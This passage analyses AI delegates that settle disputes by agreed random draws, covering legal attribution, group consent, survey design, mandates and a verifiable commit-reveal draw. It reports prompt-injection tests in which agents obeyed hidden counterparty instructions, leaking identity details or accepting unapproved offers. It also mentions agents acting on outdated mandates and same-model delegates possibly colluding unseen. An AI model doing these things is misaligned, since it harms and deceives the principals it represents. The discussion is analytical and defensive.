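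There would be a better reason to apply Article 8 if the other side had tricked the delegate. In some of Liu's tests, the other party hid an instruction in its messages, such as an order to accept its offer. Depending on the model, agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of these negotiations, either giving away identity details or accepting an offer that needed the principal's approval. A company whose delegate accepted a draw for this reason would have a strong case under Article 8, because the other side deliberately caused the unexpected acceptance.

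Directors have another reason to be careful, because they owe the company duties of care and loyalty. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the decision. A board paper that compared $600,000 from the draw with $400,000 from the lawsuit would be good evidence that the directors informed themselves. Directors who never asked what their delegate could agree to would be in a weaker position. Even then, a director's breach of duty does not usually free the company from a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, so the company would still lose the domain even if shareholders who objected to the draw punished the directors.

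### Groups that nobody can sign for

Suppose two wings of a protest movement both want the only permit for a rally in a city square on an important anniversary. Their AI delegates agree to a fair draw. The losing wing's members say they never agreed to it and march to the square anyway.

In England and other common-law countries, an unincorporated association generally has no legal existence apart from its members, so it cannot make a contract in its own name. The people who made or authorised the agreement may be personally liable, but the other members usually are not. If a court applied Article 7 of the model law, it would probably attribute the delegate's action to the organiser who set it up. If the draw required a group to call off a march, winning a case against that organiser would not stop several thousand other people from marching.

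The members of a loose movement also have a political argument against being bound by the result. A state's constitution or a company's rules determine who speaks for it, but a loose movement may have no such rules and no list of members. Anyone who dislikes the result can deny that the organiser represented them, or leave and start a new group. An armed movement might split this way, and the new faction could keep fighting.

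A vote before the draw would make the result harder to disown, at least for those who took part. The organisers could also sign in their own names and each put up some of their own money. A simpler solution is for the city to run the draw and give the permit to the winner. If the losing wing defied the result, it would then be in conflict with the police as well as its rivals. This works only when an outsider controls what the groups are fighting over.

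### Is the objection to the AI or to the draw?

A court can make a company honour a draw even if its shareholders find the draw illegitimate, but a movement needs its members to accept the result, and a government needs enough of its voters to accept it. Members or voters might object because a machine negotiated the settlement, because a lottery decided it, or because a machine agreed to a lottery.

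Studies have examined lotteries and algorithms separately. Only about a quarter of respondents to the Swiss survey on nuclear waste accepted a lottery. The survey did not involve AI, so the low figure reflects an objection to the lottery. In studies without a lottery, Ozer and colleagues found that consulting an algorithm made little difference to how much a judge was blamed.

The comparison suggests that the draw is a bigger obstacle than the AI, but it is weak because one survey measured acceptance in Switzerland and the other measured blame in the United States. The AI also advised a judge who had the final say, whereas a delegate with full discretion would settle the terms itself. People may object much more to an AI that decides than to one that advises.

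A survey about the shrine could separate objections to the AI from objections to the draw by giving respondents different versions of the same story. Either a diplomat or an AI would negotiate, and A would either lose a draw it had a 60% chance of winning or receive a payment for giving up the shrine. Suppose 60% of respondents accept the diplomat's payment, 50% the AI's payment and 35% the diplomat's draw. Acceptance is then 10 percentage points lower with the AI and 25 points lower with the draw. If the objections add up, 25% should accept the AI's draw. If only 10% did, that would show an extra objection to letting a machine gamble, which neither of the existing surveys could detect.

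The payment should be large enough that respondents consider it as good for A as the draw was before anyone knew the result. The survey should also ask some people before they learn who won, because people who have just lost may reject any procedure.

### When the principal gives consent

A principal can approve each deal, give the delegate a mandate in advance, or leave everything to the delegate. These arrangements differ mainly in when an aversion to chance can stop a draw.

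| Arrangement | What the principal decides | When aversion can return |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each deal | Whether to accept this draw at these odds | At the moment of approval |
| Mandate in advance | Which odds are acceptable, before talks begin | When writing the mandate, or when changing it later |
| Full discretion | Which delegate to send | When choosing the delegate, or after losing |

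Aversion to chance can have the most influence when the principal must approve each deal. The minister has to put her name to a particular lottery for a particular shrine while her critics are already watching. B also has to reveal what odds it would accept before it knows whether A will agree, and A's parliament can send the delegate back to ask for more. Pan and colleagues used this arrangement in their tests, where the user had to consent to the deal.

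Parliament might authorise in advance "any binding procedure, random or not, that gives A at least a 55% chance of the shrine". It would vote before anyone knew whether the talks would lead to a draw. The abstract wording might also make the mandate easier to accept, since Keren and Teigen's students were much readier to accept "a random device" than a coin toss. If parliament also promised to ratify any agreement within the limits, ratification would again be close to its older form, a check that the envoy had stayed within his authority.

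A mandate that expressly allows draws also has a legal advantage, because a company that has authorised its delegate in writing to settle by draw can hardly claim under Article 8 that it could not have expected a draw.

A principal may lose her nerve and narrow the mandate during the talks. The delegate may then rely on the old limit, as some of Liu's agents did, unless software checks the current mandate before each binding step. But to keep aversion from returning at the last minute, both sides would have to agree on a deadline, before the draw, for changing their mandates.

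A minister who gives her delegate full discretion doesn't have to decide during the talks whether to accept a draw, and she may find that attractive. But she can choose a delegate she knows will refuse draws, and if it accepts one and loses, she may refuse to honour a decision she never made. Since a human must still sign for a state, she can also object at the signing, unless she has promised to sign whatever the delegate agrees to.

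An advance mandate seems most useful for a principal who accepts on reflection that a draw is better than a war but expects to hesitate when the time comes. It does not help a principal who would refuse a draw even on reflection. For example, if a parliament rejects all draws when it writes the mandate, the delegate cannot agree to one.

### A draw that both sides can check

People may suspect cheating even when a draw is properly authorised. Two governments can avoid this suspicion without trusting each other or a third party to pick the winner.

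Suppose the agreed result is a number from 0 to 99, with A winning on 0 to 59 and B on 60 to 99. The draw has four steps:

1. Each side secretly picks a number from 0 to 99 and adds a long random string of characters.
2. Each side runs the number and string through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code.
3. Once both codes are public, each side reveals its number and string, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that they match the code.
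4. The two sides add the numbers and keep the last two digits of the sum.

If A picked 47 and B picked 88, the sum is 135 and the result is 35 (addition modulo 100), so A wins. As in the draw that Kalai and colleagues describe, the result is fair if at least one side picks its number at random. Neither side can change its number after publishing its code, because it is practically impossible to find a different number and string that produce the same code.

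The string is necessary because there are only 100 possible numbers. If A published the code for 47 alone, B could calculate the code for every number from 0 to 99 and see which one matched. B could then pick 20, which makes the result 67 and gives B the shrine. A random 128-bit string adds about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each number, far too many to try.

Neither government should let a language model pick its number, since models favour some numbers over others. Delegates built on the same model might also coordinate on a result without telling their principals. An official on each side can prevent both problems by rolling two ten-sided dice and entering the number without showing it to the delegate.

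The side that reveals last can still cheat by withdrawing. Suppose A has revealed 47. B sees from its own 88 that it has lost, and claims that a computer failure has destroyed its string. If the two sides start again, B's overall chance of winning rises from 40% to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, and a second excuse would raise it to about 78%.

The agreement should therefore treat a failure to reveal by a set deadline as a loss. To allow for real computer failures, each side could leave a copy of its number and string with a neutral party, who would open it at the deadline. The sides should hand over these copies only after both have published their codes. By then, neither side could use a leak to change its number, and a side that withdrew after learning it had lost would still lose.

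To support the deadline, each side could deposit money or other assets with the neutral party and forfeit them if it failed to reveal. But a deposit large enough to discourage a false excuse may be too small to discourage a refusal to give up the shrine.

### Getting the loser to give up the prize

The easiest solution for the two companies is escrow, in which a neutral agent takes control of the disputed domain before the draw and transfers it to the winner. The loser does not have to do anything, so it cannot gain by delaying. It could still sue, but it would have to explain to a court why a draw it had authorised and could check should not count.

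The two states cannot place a shrine in escrow, although a neutral force might occupy it. Otherwise, each state would have to deposit enough to make an attack unattractive, which means more than 40 for A and more than 20 for B, the same as for any other penalty for breach. If each side thinks there is only an 80% chance that the holder would confiscate the deposit, the minimums rise to 50 and 25.

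Blame for losing the draw raises the required deposits further. Suppose a minister faces a penalty of 25 for losing the draw but escapes it if she refuses to hand over the shrine and goes to war. If the holder is certain to confiscate, A's deposit must then exceed 65 and B's must exceed 45. So an aversion to chance that didn't prevent the draw could still prevent the handover. The holder must also keep the deposit for as long as the loser might gain by attacking, since returning it removes the deterrent.

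A deposit of this kind needs a holder whom both states trust and neither can threaten. Forethought also points out that escrow cannot hold wealth that does not yet exist, so B could not deposit the income it hopes to earn from future pilgrims.

Forethought considers several ways for great powers to enforce deals when no higher authority exists. One is for both sides to grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. This works only if no single violation can be decisive. A draw for the shrine doesn't meet that condition, because the loser has to give up everything at once and can break the agreement in one step.

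A and B could also draw for 30 years of control instead of permanent ownership. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made the treaty possible. The loser of a draw for a limited term would have less to fear, but both sides might spend the final years arming for the next negotiation.

AI might also make new kinds of commitment possible. A state could give an AI system the power to damage the state's own assets if its government broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect the system. Or both states could build a joint force under AI control, strong enough to defend the winner. Forethought is more hopeful than not about such arrangements, but it acknowledges that one side may be unable to verify what the other's system would do. It also thinks leaders may find these methods too strange and untested to use. A minister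 who already refuses to risk the shrine on a lottery seems unlikely to let an AI control an army to enforce the result.

Without some such force, A can still attack after losing. The treaty would make the attack unlawful, and the deposit would make it more expensive, but neither would stop A's soldiers. This is Powell's commitment problem, and an AI delegate cannot solve it by being willing to accept a draw. Some losers will honour a result that nobody enforces. Most did in the coin-flip experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, but only a few dollars were at stake.

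A checkable draw can still make an attack harder to justify. A's government could not credibly tell its allies or its own voters that B had rigged the result, because anyone could add 47 and 88 and verify the codes. That matters most to a government that depends on allies or expects to need other states to trust its promises. A government that cares about neither would forfeit only its deposit, besides its losses in the war.
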